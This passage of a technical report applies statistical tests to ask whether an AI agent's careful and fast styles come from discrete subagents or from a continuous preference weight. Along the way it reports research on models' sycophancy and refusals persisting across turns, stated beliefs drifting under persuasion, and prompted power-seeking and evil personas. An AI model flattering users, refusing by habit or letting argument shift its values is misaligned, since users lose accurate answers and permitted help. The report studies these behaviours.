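A sweep can also produce a loop even when the agent has no unusual state. If the agent has already read the documentation for a careful fix, finishing that fix takes less work, so a consistent agent would be more inclined to finish it. The engineer should therefore give the agent a new, unrelated bug at each step of the sweep, so that earlier work cannot change the value of the options.

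### Carryover in conversations

Carryover is a simpler form of persistence, in which a behaviour shown at one turn is more likely at the next. The most direct measurements come from Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, who studied three behaviours: hallucination (stating something false), refusal, and sycophancy (going along with the user's view). They treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−), in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one:

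$$T=\begin{pmatrix}P(+\mid+)&P(-\mid+)\\P(+\mid-)&P(-\mid-)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace of this matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put. Since $P(-\mid-)=1-P(+\mid-)$, it equals

$$\text{Tr}(T)=1+\big[P(+\mid+)-P(+\mid-)\big].$$

If the previous turn makes no difference, the bracket is zero and the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means the behaviour is more likely when it has just occurred. The bracket also sets how fast the effect fades in such a chain, because the gap shrinks by that factor at every further turn.

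For each of three open models and six sets of questions, Simhi and colleagues generated 100 conversations of 20 turns. They ordered the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar in meaning, and had the model always give its most probable answer. Averaged over models and question sets, the trace was 1.31. It was about 1.13 for hallucination, 1.14 and 1.33 for the two kinds of sycophancy, and 1.57 and 1.59 for refusal. In the first refusal set, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. If the chain were exactly right, this gap of 57 percentage points would shrink to 19 by the third turn after the refusal or answer. But the states two and three turns back also had small effects of their own, so the memory is somewhat longer than the chain implies.

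A trace above 1 does not require any influence of one turn on the next. If each conversation has its own fixed probability $p$ of showing the behaviour, and the turns are otherwise independent, pooling the conversations gives

$$\text{Tr}(T)=1+\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

This report's two classes, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, give a trace of 1.36, and a smooth spread of probabilities from 0 to 1 gives 1.33. So an engineer could not tell from a trace of 1.31 in her logs whether the agent had carryover, two classes or a continuous range of weights.

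In this experiment, such variation most likely comes from the questions. Sorting them by similarity puts dangerous requests next to each other, so a model without memory would refuse several in a row. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the mean trace fell to 1.06, and for refusal it fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They take this to mean that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. That may be true, but shuffling also breaks up the runs of similar questions, which would lower the trace even in a model without memory.

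They partly addressed this by comparing one model's answers to the same question after different previous states. In this check, on Llama-3.1-8B, the two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to about 1.17 and 1.05 for the refusal sets, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 for both hallucination sets. Some carryover remains, but for refusal it is much smaller than in the headline figures. The comparison is rough because the headline figures average three models and the check used a smaller pool of questions. They also did not assign the previous state at random, and the earlier questions could still differ.

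Simhi and colleagues also averaged the models' activations at the start of answers that showed a behaviour and at the start of answers that did not, then measured the angle between the two averages. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. Angles ranged from 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and from 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. They call this a "geometric trap", in which widely separated states are hard to leave, but acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

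The shuffled conversations count against the stronger reading of that phrase. When the topics were shuffled, the angles for refusal stayed between 32 and 69 degrees, but most of the persistence disappeared. Wide separation is therefore not enough to trap a model. It also doesn't imply two discrete states, because the average activations of strongly and weakly refused requests would be far apart even if many requests lay in between.

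### The transcript as the hidden state

In a language model, the memory is in the transcript. The network's weights do not change during a conversation, so earlier turns can affect the next answer only through text the model can read again, or through stored calculations that the text fully determines. The same transcript therefore gives the same probabilities, whatever mood the agent seemed to be in when it wrote it. For the bug-fixing agent, the transcript has to include any private reasoning that stays in the input, any notes saved for later, and the state of the files.

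This allows a control that would be impossible with a person. The engineer records two episodes on the same bugs, one in which the user mentions an urgent deadline and the agent works fast, and another in which the user is relaxed and the agent works carefully. She then combines each set of user messages with each set of agent steps to make four transcripts, and restores the files to match each one. She adds the same relaxed message and the same new bug to the end of all four.

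If the next choice follows the agent's earlier steps regardless of what the user said, the agent is continuing the style of those steps. If it follows the user's earlier messages instead, the old deadline is still directly affecting the choice. Another version could attribute the earlier steps to a different agent to test whether authorship matters. The replacement steps should be ones the same model produced, since badly forged steps could change behaviour just by being odd.

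Replacing the answers also guards against feedback that can make a continuous state look like separate types. An agent's own earlier steps could shift its behaviour gradually, as the persona examples did in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment. Suppose an agent starts at even odds, and each careful step adds 0.5 to its log-odds of being careful next time, while each fast step subtracts 0.5. About 27% of ten-step episodes will be entirely careful or entirely fast, compared with 0.2% if the steps had no influence. The engineer would see both kinds of episode, but they would differ only in a running tally that chance pushed one way or the other. Swapping the earlier steps would reverse both the tally and the style.

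That result would remove the main reason to think that persistence after a switch requires a part that itself persists, but it would not rule out subagents. Two parts could both read the transcript, and the record of recent steps could determine which one acts.

### Language as a gate

The language of a conversation is a natural candidate for a gate because it is clear and categorical, and a user can change it between messages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examined whether the model Qwen3-32B represents its assistant character the same way in 31 languages. For each language, they computed a direction called the Assistant Axis by taking the model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracting the average when it played other roles. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for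 identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

The similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so noise in the procedure explains little of the difference. The axes also had much in common. When Yoo and colleagues broke each axis down into components associated with particular words, the first component was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

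The similarity between a language's axis and the English axis rose with that language's share of pages in a large web archive, averaging 0.577 for languages with little text, 0.777 for those in the middle and 0.846 for those with a lot. The position of the model's default state along the English axis followed a similar gradient. A gate that selected among a few distinct assistants should instead sort the languages into a few groups, with nearly identical axes inside each group. The pattern looks more graded than that, and could come from one assistant that the model learned less well in some languages than in others.

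Chinese is the exception, since its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one despite the plentiful Chinese text on the web. Its mean similarity to the other 29 non-English axes is 0.509, while those 29 average 0.785 among themselves. The model's default and role-playing states are also further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may contain an extra component, perhaps related to following rules on politically sensitive topics. The switch into Chinese is therefore the best place to look for evidence that language works as a gate in this model.

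These comparisons between languages do not show what happens during a shift from one to another. Researchers could write messages that are 10% Chinese, then 20% and so on, and check whether the activations change gradually or abruptly. They could also switch a conversation into Chinese and back, and check whether the default state returns to where it began. Both tests should measure choices as well as activations, since two languages could have different axes and still lead to the same preferences.

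### Drift as context accumulates

Preferences can also shift when nothing in the context marks a switch. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9%. When the models read long political texts instead, the largest shift was 27.2%, in Grok 4. The shift from conservative texts generally kept growing as the reading went from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while the shift from progressive texts tended to come early.

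Geng and colleagues found a difference in timing that counts against a single gate. They measured the models' stated positions and also their behaviour, which they tested by having the models choose between tools or actions that implied a stance. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. If one gate had replaced a whole set of preferences, both should have changed together. But the two measures used different tasks, and another model judged the stance behind each action, so the difference in timing is suggestive at most.

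The gradual rise is an average, so it could come from individual positions that each flip suddenly at a different round, rather than from preferences that drift. GPT-5's agreement ratings moved by an average of 29 points out of 100 during debate, which could likewise reflect either a moderate shift on every question or a near-complete reversal on a minority of them. Asking the same question after every round, in many copies of one conversation, would distinguish these cases.

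### Steps and ramps in neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for a decade over the same ambiguity in the brain. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the firing rate of certain neurons in the parietal cortex, averaged across trials, gradually rises or falls. This could reflect accumulating evidence, as many researchers thought, or sudden jumps that happen at different times on different trials. For example, if a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 700 milliseconds, its average rate rises in a straight line over that period.

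Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted both accounts to individual trials from 40 such neurons. The stepping model fitted better for 31 of them. Support was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also better reproduced how much the firing varied from trial to trial. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, replied that the conclusion rested on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that the stepping model explained existing data less well. A follow-up, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave both models a more flexible description of spiking and still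 found more neurons that stepped than ramped. It then extended the ramping model as well, and its title attributes the responses to both stepping and ramping.

Better recordings changed the argument more than better fits did. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 neurons at once, which let them combine many neurons into one signal for each decision. The signal wandered gradually, its variance grew over time, and its values at different moments were correlated roughly as steady drift with random noise predicts. One of their weightings of the neurons was designed to find ramps, but a standard statistical summary and a plain average of the neurons tied to one target gave similar traces.

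This is good evidence that the population changes gradually during a single decision, but it does not show that each neuron does. Latimer and colleagues had pointed out that neurons stepping at different times could add up to a smooth ramp, and had called for simultaneous recordings to test this. In a language model, individual components could likewise switch on or off while their combined effect on the weight given to care changes gradually. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a monkey, an engineer can record every activation, but she still has to say whether her claim of discreteness is about the individual components or their combined effect.

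### Discrete strategies in mice

Research on mice comes closer to the bug-fixing agent, because it compares discrete and smooth accounts of choices. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a pattern had appeared on the left or the right. Their model is effectively a latent class logit in which the class can change between trials. Three classes described most mice well. In the "engaged" state the choice depended mainly on the pattern, and in the other two the mouse was biased towards the left or the right. A typical mouse stayed engaged for about 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13. In 83% of sessions the mouse changed state at least once within 90 trials, so the states did not only reflect differences from day to day.

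The rival account was PsyTrack, a method for inferring how an animal's strategy changes over time, described in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments* (Roy, Bak and colleagues, 2021). In Ashwood and colleagues' analysis, PsyTrack has the same logit form, but its weights drift a little at every trial. The three-state model predicted held-out choices better than PsyTrack for all 37 mice.

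They then fitted both models to simulated data with a known answer, a check that comparisons of this kind often lack. The discrete model did better when the simulated mouse had discrete states, and the two models did about equally well when its weights varied smoothly. A tie on real data would therefore have been ambiguous, but this kind of smooth variation did not produce a clear win for the discrete model. An engineer comparing the two accounts of an agent's steps should run the same check, using simulated episodes as long as the real ones.

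The check covered only one kind of smooth variation, and weights that drift slowly most of the time but occasionally move fast might still look discrete. Prediction also kept improving slightly with four and five states. The fourth state tended to split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases, as one might expect if the states partly approximate a continuum. Ashwood and colleagues kept three states because they were easier to interpret.

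They also found that response times, which the model had not used, differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse. The states are therefore more than an artefact of the fitting, although a smoothly varying level of engagement could also affect response times. Arousal, for example, varies continuously, and *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links it to mice's switching between performance states. Neural evidence is more telling. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* reports that earlier work with this type of model showed that mice rely on distinct neural circuits in different states, which there would be no reason to expect if a weight were drifting smoothly.

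## Whether episodes keep their class across tasks and over time

A subagent that controls an episode should influence more than one kind of decision. If the bug-fixing agent has a careful part, then in episodes where it runs every test, it should also tend to read the documentation and ask before deleting a file. An engineer can check this by sorting episodes into classes based on the agent's behavior on one kind of task, then using those classes to predict its behavior on another.

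### Sorting episodes into classes

Nobody observes an episode's class directly, so she has to infer it from choices. If class $s$ has preference weights $\beta_s$ and makes up a share $\pi_s$ of episodes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an episode with choices $y_1,\dots,y_T$ belongs to it:

$$P(s\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)=\frac{\pi_s\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid\beta_s)}{\sum_{r}\pi_r\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid\beta_r)}.$$

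Take the two equally common classes used earlier, which choose the careful plan with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and an episode with three careful choices out of four. The probability that it belongs to the careful class is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^3\times0.2}{0.5\times0.8^3\times0.2+0.5\times0.2^3\times0.8}=\frac{0.0512}{0.0544}\approx 94\%.$$

Each careful choice multiplies the odds that an episode is careful by four, and each fast choice divides them by four, so three careful choices and one fast one give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. The probability also depends on the share of episodes that are careful. If that share were only a tenth, the same four choices would give 64%.

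Assigning each episode to its more probable class, and breaking ties at random, would misclassify about 10% of episodes with four choices and fewer than 1% of those with twenty. The formula also assumes that choices are independent once the class is known. If the agent tends to repeat itself, three careful choices in a row provide less evidence than three independent ones would.

### Freezing the classes and changing the task

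The engineer first fits the two classes to one family of decisions, such as those about running tests, and then freezes the classes. She collects new episodes, computes each episode's class probabilities from its decisions about tests, and uses those probabilities to predict its decisions about deleting files, without refitting the classes to the second family.

How much of the model she can freeze depends on whether she can describe the options in both families by their care and speed. If she can, the frozen preference weights predict the log-odds in the second family directly. If she can't, she can freeze only the class probabilities and use a separate set of episodes to estimate how often the agent asks before deleting in each class. This second version is easier to pass, because it tests whether the same episodes group together but not whether they have the same preferences. The first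 version still needs some allowance for noise, because choices about deletion may be more random, which would pull both classes towards 50% without any change in how they trade care against speed.

Both families of decisions have to come from the same episode, so the agent's choices in one could influence its choices in the other and make the two agree. The engineer can avoid most of this carryover by copying the episode after a shared opening, then giving one copy the decisions about tests and the other the decisions about deletion. The opening has to be long enough to commit the agent to a style, because two copies with no shared steps would be two new episodes.

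To score the predictions, she needs a baseline. Suppose she sorts the episodes separately on each family, and 90% of them are careful on tests and 90% on deletion. Even if the two were unrelated, the labels would agree in $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of episodes. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, asks how much of the remaining room the agreement fills:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

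If the labels actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/0.18\approx0.44$, which is much less impressive than 90%.

Separate fits also run into label switching, because the software numbers the classes arbitrarily. Class 1 may be the careful one for tests and the fast one for deletion, and the 90% agreement would then appear as 10% although the agent had not changed. Matching the classes by their weight on care usually solves this. Another solution is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently the two fits group the same pairs of episodes together or keep them apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and in this example it is 0.39 however the classes are numbered. Frozen classes avoid the problem because their labels carry over.

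Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used the adjusted Rand index to compare groupings of 65 countries, based on survey answers that five language models gave on the countries' behalf. They grouped the countries by all six of the survey's cultural dimensions, then by every smaller set of dimensions. With few dimensions, the groupings matched the full one little better than chance, and with many the index rose above 0.8. Human data followed a similar pattern. But the smaller sets were part of the full one, so the index had to approach 1 as dimensions were added. Comparing classes based on all of an AI's tasks with classes based on some of them would have the same flaw.

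### Why a stable class can still be a continuous weight

If the frozen classes predict decisions about deletion well, a continuous weight that stays fixed for the episode would predict them too. After three careful choices out of four, the two-class model gives a 76% probability that the next choice will be careful. The probability is 67% if the chance of a careful choice is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 across episodes. Under both models, episodes with careful choices on one task tend to have careful choices on the other, so predicting better than chance rules out only an agent whose preferences are unrelated across tasks.

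The two accounts make different predictions about how episodes in the same class differ. Suppose the AI makes twenty choices about tests in each episode, and its log-odds of a careful choice in that episode are the same for deletion as for tests.

| Careful choices about tests, out of 20 | Expected careful rate on deletion, two classes | Expected careful rate on deletion, continuous spread |
|---|---|---|
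| 12 | 80% | 59% |
| 16 | 80% | 77% |
| 20 | 80% | 95% |

If there are two classes, all three kinds of episode almost certainly belong to the careful one and differ only by chance. An engineer who already knows the class should then gain nothing from knowing that one episode was careful 20 times and another only 12, whereas she should gain a lot from knowing this if the weight is continuous.

This is a case of local independence, which means that a unit's answers on different tasks are uncorrelated once its class is known. Local independence is a sharper test than stability. Suppose each episode gets a score for care on each task, and the scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.8 across episodes. If that correlation comes entirely from two classes with no variation inside them, it falls to 0 within each class.

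Now suppose a normally distributed weight $W$ produces the correlation, and the engineer mistakes its upper and lower halves for classes. Set the variance of $W$ and of each score to 1, so that each score is $\sqrt{0.8}\,W$ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.2. Splitting $W$ at its median reduces its variance within each half to $1-2/\pi\approx0.363$. The correlation that remains within a half is

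$$\frac{0.8\times0.363}{0.8\times0.363+0.2}\approx0.59.$$

Most of the correlation survives because episodes in the upper half still range from slightly careful to extremely careful.

In practice she can't see $W$ or the true class, so she has to sort episodes by their scores, and even a few sorting mistakes can distort the test. Suppose she sorts episodes by whether their score on a third task is above average. If there are two true classes, this misplaces only 2.3% of episodes, but scores on the other two tasks still have a correlation of 0.26 within the groups, because the misplaced episodes score far from the rest of their group on both tasks. If the weight is continuous, the remaining correlation is 0.66. Sorting by the average of four other tasks lowers the correlation to about 0 with two classes and 0.62 with a continuous weight. She should therefore use several tasks to assign the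 class and keep two more for the test.

A remaining correlation does not refute classes, though. Some careful episodes may be more careful than others, or the two tasks may share something besides the class, such as a slow test suite. The engineer also has to fix the number of classes before running the test. If she keeps adding classes until the correlation disappears, the result does not show that the classes are real, because a continuous weight cut into enough narrow slices will also have little correlation left within each slice. Three slices are not enough in this example, since the correlation within each of the outer two is still 0.53.

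### Meehl's taxometric method

Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades using taxometrics, a method that Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed to find out whether a trait varies by degree or marks a real category, which they called a taxon. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* describes a taxon as having distinct boundaries, whereas a continuous trait needs a cut-off set by convention.

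One of Meehl's procedures, MAXCOV, avoids having to assign anyone to a class. It sorts the cases by their score on one measure, cuts them into slices, and computes the covariance of two other measures within each slice. If a slice contains a share $p$ of the careful class, and the classes differ by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ on the two other measures, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_1\Delta_2 .$$

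It is close to zero in slices that contain only one class, and highest where the classes mix equally. With a normally distributed weight it is the same in every slice. For three tasks that all correlate at 0.8, the two accounts give the following values:

| Score on the third task, in standard deviations from the mean | Covariance of the other two, two classes | Covariance of the other two, normal weight |
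|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| −0.45 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| +0.45 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| +0.90 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Real plots are less clear, partly because few episodes fall near the middle, where the peak should be. When the classes are this far apart, only about 24 episodes in a thousand are within a tenth of a standard deviation of it. A skewed weight can also make the curve rise at one end, much as a small class would. Early researchers ran several procedures and judged the plots by eye.

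From 2007, researchers could use simulation instead. A program generates artificial data sets that resemble the real one, some with two classes and some with a continuous trait, and runs the same procedure on all of them. The comparison curve fit index then measures whether the real curve is closer to the curves from the two-class data or to those from the continuous data. Values above 0.55 favour two classes, values below 0.45 favour a continuous trait, and values in between are ambiguous.

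In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) collected 317 findings that used the index, from 183 articles on topics such as depression, personality and addiction. Of these, 75.7% were dimensional, 16.7% favoured a category and 7.6% were ambiguous. Among 185 findings from studies without the index, 57.8% favoured a category. The difference was larger for schizotypy, a proneness to unusual beliefs and experiences. A category was favoured in 29 of 33 schizotypy findings without the index, compared with 1 of 11 with it.

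The index seems reliable, at least on the kind of data psychologists use. Haslam and colleagues cite simulations in which its average over several procedures identified the true structure 99.4% of the time. They also checked whether researchers were missing rare categories, and found that larger samples gave no more categorical results than smaller ones. A few candidate categories remained, including problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and autism, though most were supported by only a single replication.

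A weaker correlation inside the supposed groups is not enough on its own to show that they are separate classes. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, one set of three measures had an average correlation of 0.31 in the whole sample, 0.12 in the 8% who made up the supposed callous group, and 0.27 in everyone else. The comparison index was 0.316, which clearly favors a dimensional structure, even though the near-independence inside the small group might suggest a class.

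The 16.7% describes differences between people on topics that psychologists chose to study. There is no reason for a language model's episodes to have the same proportion of real categories, so none of this shows that AI systems vary continuously. The bias came from having no continuous data to compare with, and that lesson about method applies more directly. As with the dip test, an engineer should compare the real episodes with ones simulated from her best continuous model.

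### Consistency across tasks in language models

Studies of language models test whether a whole model has consistent preferences, mostly using separate short queries. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the preferences of five unnamed frontier models from two developers among 72 entities with varied causes and types of work. Each model chose between all 2,556 pairs five times, and also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The rankings from the paired choices and the single answers had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

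Slama and colleagues then tested whether these preferences predicted behaviour on other tasks. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the advice correlated with the model's preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often when the question involved entities they liked less. On reading-comprehension questions where a correct answer supposedly earned money for an entity, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear pattern. The differences were tiny. One model, for example, scored 88.9% for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, they found no effect of preference, but the test was too small to detect a weak one.

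The donation result is less surprising than the correlations suggest, because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The weak effect on accuracy is not strong evidence against stable preferences, because a model whose training rewarded correct answers may prefer one charity and still answer every question as well as it can.

These correlations are also across entities, whereas testing class membership requires correlations across episodes. If a fifth of a model's episodes came from a class that ranked the entities in reverse, the pairwise preferences and the donation advice would both still recover the majority's ranking, because each score averages hundreds of separate queries, and the correlation between them would stay high. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) has the same limitation. It fitted utilities to the choices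 of seven models and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, which is good evidence of one dominant ranking in each model and domain, but not of how individual episodes vary around it.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, ran a test much closer to the frozen-class test, but with continuous weights. They gave three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, fifteen standard choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment. The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In the first, players paid into a common fund; in the second, they had to contribute enough to avoid a collective loss; and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

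Abels and colleagues used each set of choices to estimate the weights on money, equality and the environment, and the share of the money weight that went to the partner's earnings. They estimated limits on decision-making at the same time, such as short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and random lapses. Otherwise, a model that failed to plan ahead might look selfish.

With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally in the standard tasks. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's earnings. Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the standard tasks, without refitting, to predict the last round of each game, when planning ahead no longer matters. In every combination of model and game, the model earned more for itself than these estimates predicted. Estimates from one game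 did help somewhat to predict the other games, even without refitting.

They also tested 24 personas by describing different priorities in the prompt. The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 across settings. But a persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.95 in the standard tasks, 0.88 and 0.99 in the first two games, and only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Restraint in that game can both protect the environment and raise the player's own earnings, so a player's choices may reveal less about its motives. An engineer choosing a second family of tasks should likewise check that the careful and fast classes would choose differently in it.

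The failure to predict games from standard tasks counts against a single set of weights that governs everything the model does, but not against discrete types. A gate could select generous weights for questions that resemble a survey and selfish ones for games. Sorting episodes by their choices in one kind of task would then fail to predict choices in the other, even though both sets of weights were real.

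Abels and colleagues pooled all the episodes for each combination of model, persona and game, so they could not tell whether some episodes were consistently more generous than others. Their model does include a discrete mixture of planning ahead and looking only one step ahead, but it draws between the two separately at each decision. None of these studies tests the cross-task prediction that matters most for subagents by assigning an AI system's episodes to latent classes on one task and testing the assignment on another.

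### When the wording or format changes

A class that appears only when the options are labelled "A" and "B" is probably a habit of answering, so changing the format is a useful second task. Existing results suggest that many apparent preferences would fail this test. Khan and colleagues asked their five models 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning first also changed their preferences substantially.

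Khan and colleagues' best-known example tests the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They reproduced unequal values when they gave GPT-4o four possible answers for each pair of countries, each favouring one country or the other. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask the question. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a model may have learned to give a neutral answer whenever one is available and still favour one side when it has to act.

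Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of general questions about principles but did choose in concrete situations. They left Claude out of their main comparison, which tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions. The share of answers that favoured a principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini.

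Some of these differences are real inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five. Others are harder to interpret. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the concrete version the model had to choose a date while playing "Peter" or "Kate". An agent could answer those differently without having changed its preferences, since the first question is about what people do and the second is role-play.

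Gu and colleagues also had to start a new session for every prompt, because stating a principle often made a model's later answers in the same session more consistent with it. This is another reason to give the two families of tasks to separate copies of an episode.

### Later in the episode, in a new session and in a new version

She can assign each episode a class from its early choices and use that class to predict the later ones. If the class can change during an episode, the predictions will get worse for later choices. With two equally common classes and a 2% chance of switching at each step, only 56% of episodes would be in their original class after fifty steps. A continuous weight that drifts would also make the predictions gradually worse, so she should again look at the differences within each class. She should also mix the two families of tasks throughout the episode, because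 if all the decisions about tests come first, a class that changes over time could look like one that fails to carry over between tasks.

The model starts each new session without a transcript, so an episode's class cannot carry over, and the next episode may belong to either class. The proportion of careful and fast episodes should repeat across sessions. High reliability across sessions therefore shows that the mixing distribution is stable, whether it is discrete or continuous. If every session gave the same answers, there would be no variation between episodes to explain.

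Studies from 2026 find fairly good reliability of this kind, with exceptions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) repeatedly gave models personality questionnaires and found high reliability for each model. The models' profiles shifted between Chinese and English but remained distinctive enough to identify each model. By contrast, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models and found that noise from how questions were asked exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 model-question combinations.

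The interface can also matter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the consistency of repeated answers through the API and the public chat page. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT 5.4's thinking version had a test–retest reliability of 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the chat page. Most other gaps were much smaller. The study tested benchmark answers rather than preferences, but an engineer who fitted classes using one interface would be unwise to assume that each class has the same share of episodes in the other.

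Even a strict reliability test can miss classes. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, set its pass marks before the analysis, including an average correlation above 0.80 between rankings from five separate runs. But each run combines many comparisons into one ranking. If every comparison came from a new session, a model with two types of session could pass easily, because each run would contain a similar mixture of both.

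A new version of a model is a different trained network, so no episode or class literally continues into it from the old version. An engineer could still hold the preference weights of the old version's classes fixed and let only their shares change. If the new version's episodes fitted the same two sets of weights in different proportions, that would support the discrete account, and it would be surprising because further training could easily have changed the weights too. A poor fit would be little evidence either way, because retraining can change a real subagent's preferences just as it can change a single continuous weight.

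## Whether different personas share one internal preference representation

If the engineer can record the bug-fixing agent's activations, she can compare how the network represents its preferences in careful and fast episodes. If the two styles come from separate choosers, each with its own way of encoding value, a probe trained to read preferences in careful episodes should fail in fast ones. If one mechanism produces both styles and only its weights change, the probe should still work in fast episodes, where its readings should be higher for quick patches than for thorough fixes.

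Gilg and colleagues ran a close relative of this test, with personas in place of episode classes.

### Reading a preference from activations

They took 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, let it choose which to do, and fitted a utility to each task with the Thurstonian procedure described earlier. They then recorded the activations $h(x)$ at the end of the user's message when that message contained task $x$, and fitted a linear probe,

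$$\hat u(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b,$$

to predict the utilities. The vector $w$ is the direction in the network along which predicted utility rises. On tasks left out of the fit, predicted and actual utilities correlated at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

A probe could score well just by recognising topics, because if a model likes fiction and dislikes fraud, its preferences can be predicted from the text alone. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a list of numbers describing its content. The activation probe did better than the encoder probe on both models, and the gap was larger when the test tasks came from a topic missing from the training set. But the encoder probe also did well, and it separated harmful from benign requests better than the activation probe did at the end of the user's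 message.

Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed gives better evidence, because a probe that only recognised topics would miss the change. In one test, the prompt said, for example, that the model loved mathematics and hated cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's reading correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86 to 0.88. In another test, only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography changed, from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

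### From the Assistant to an evil persona

For the transfer test, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of many prompted personas and kept six that differed from one another: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims to be conscious, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They also included the default Assistant, with no persona prompt, for a total of seven personas.

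The evil persona is the most informative because its utilities correlate negatively with the Assistant's, at −0.146. If the Assistant's probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona would correlate with that persona's utilities at roughly $0.87\times(-0.146)\approx-0.13$. The actual correlation was +0.243. With 1,000 held-out tasks, the sampling error is only about 0.03, so the change of sign is not chance, and the probe must have captured something about the evil persona's own preferences. However, a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in that persona's utilities.

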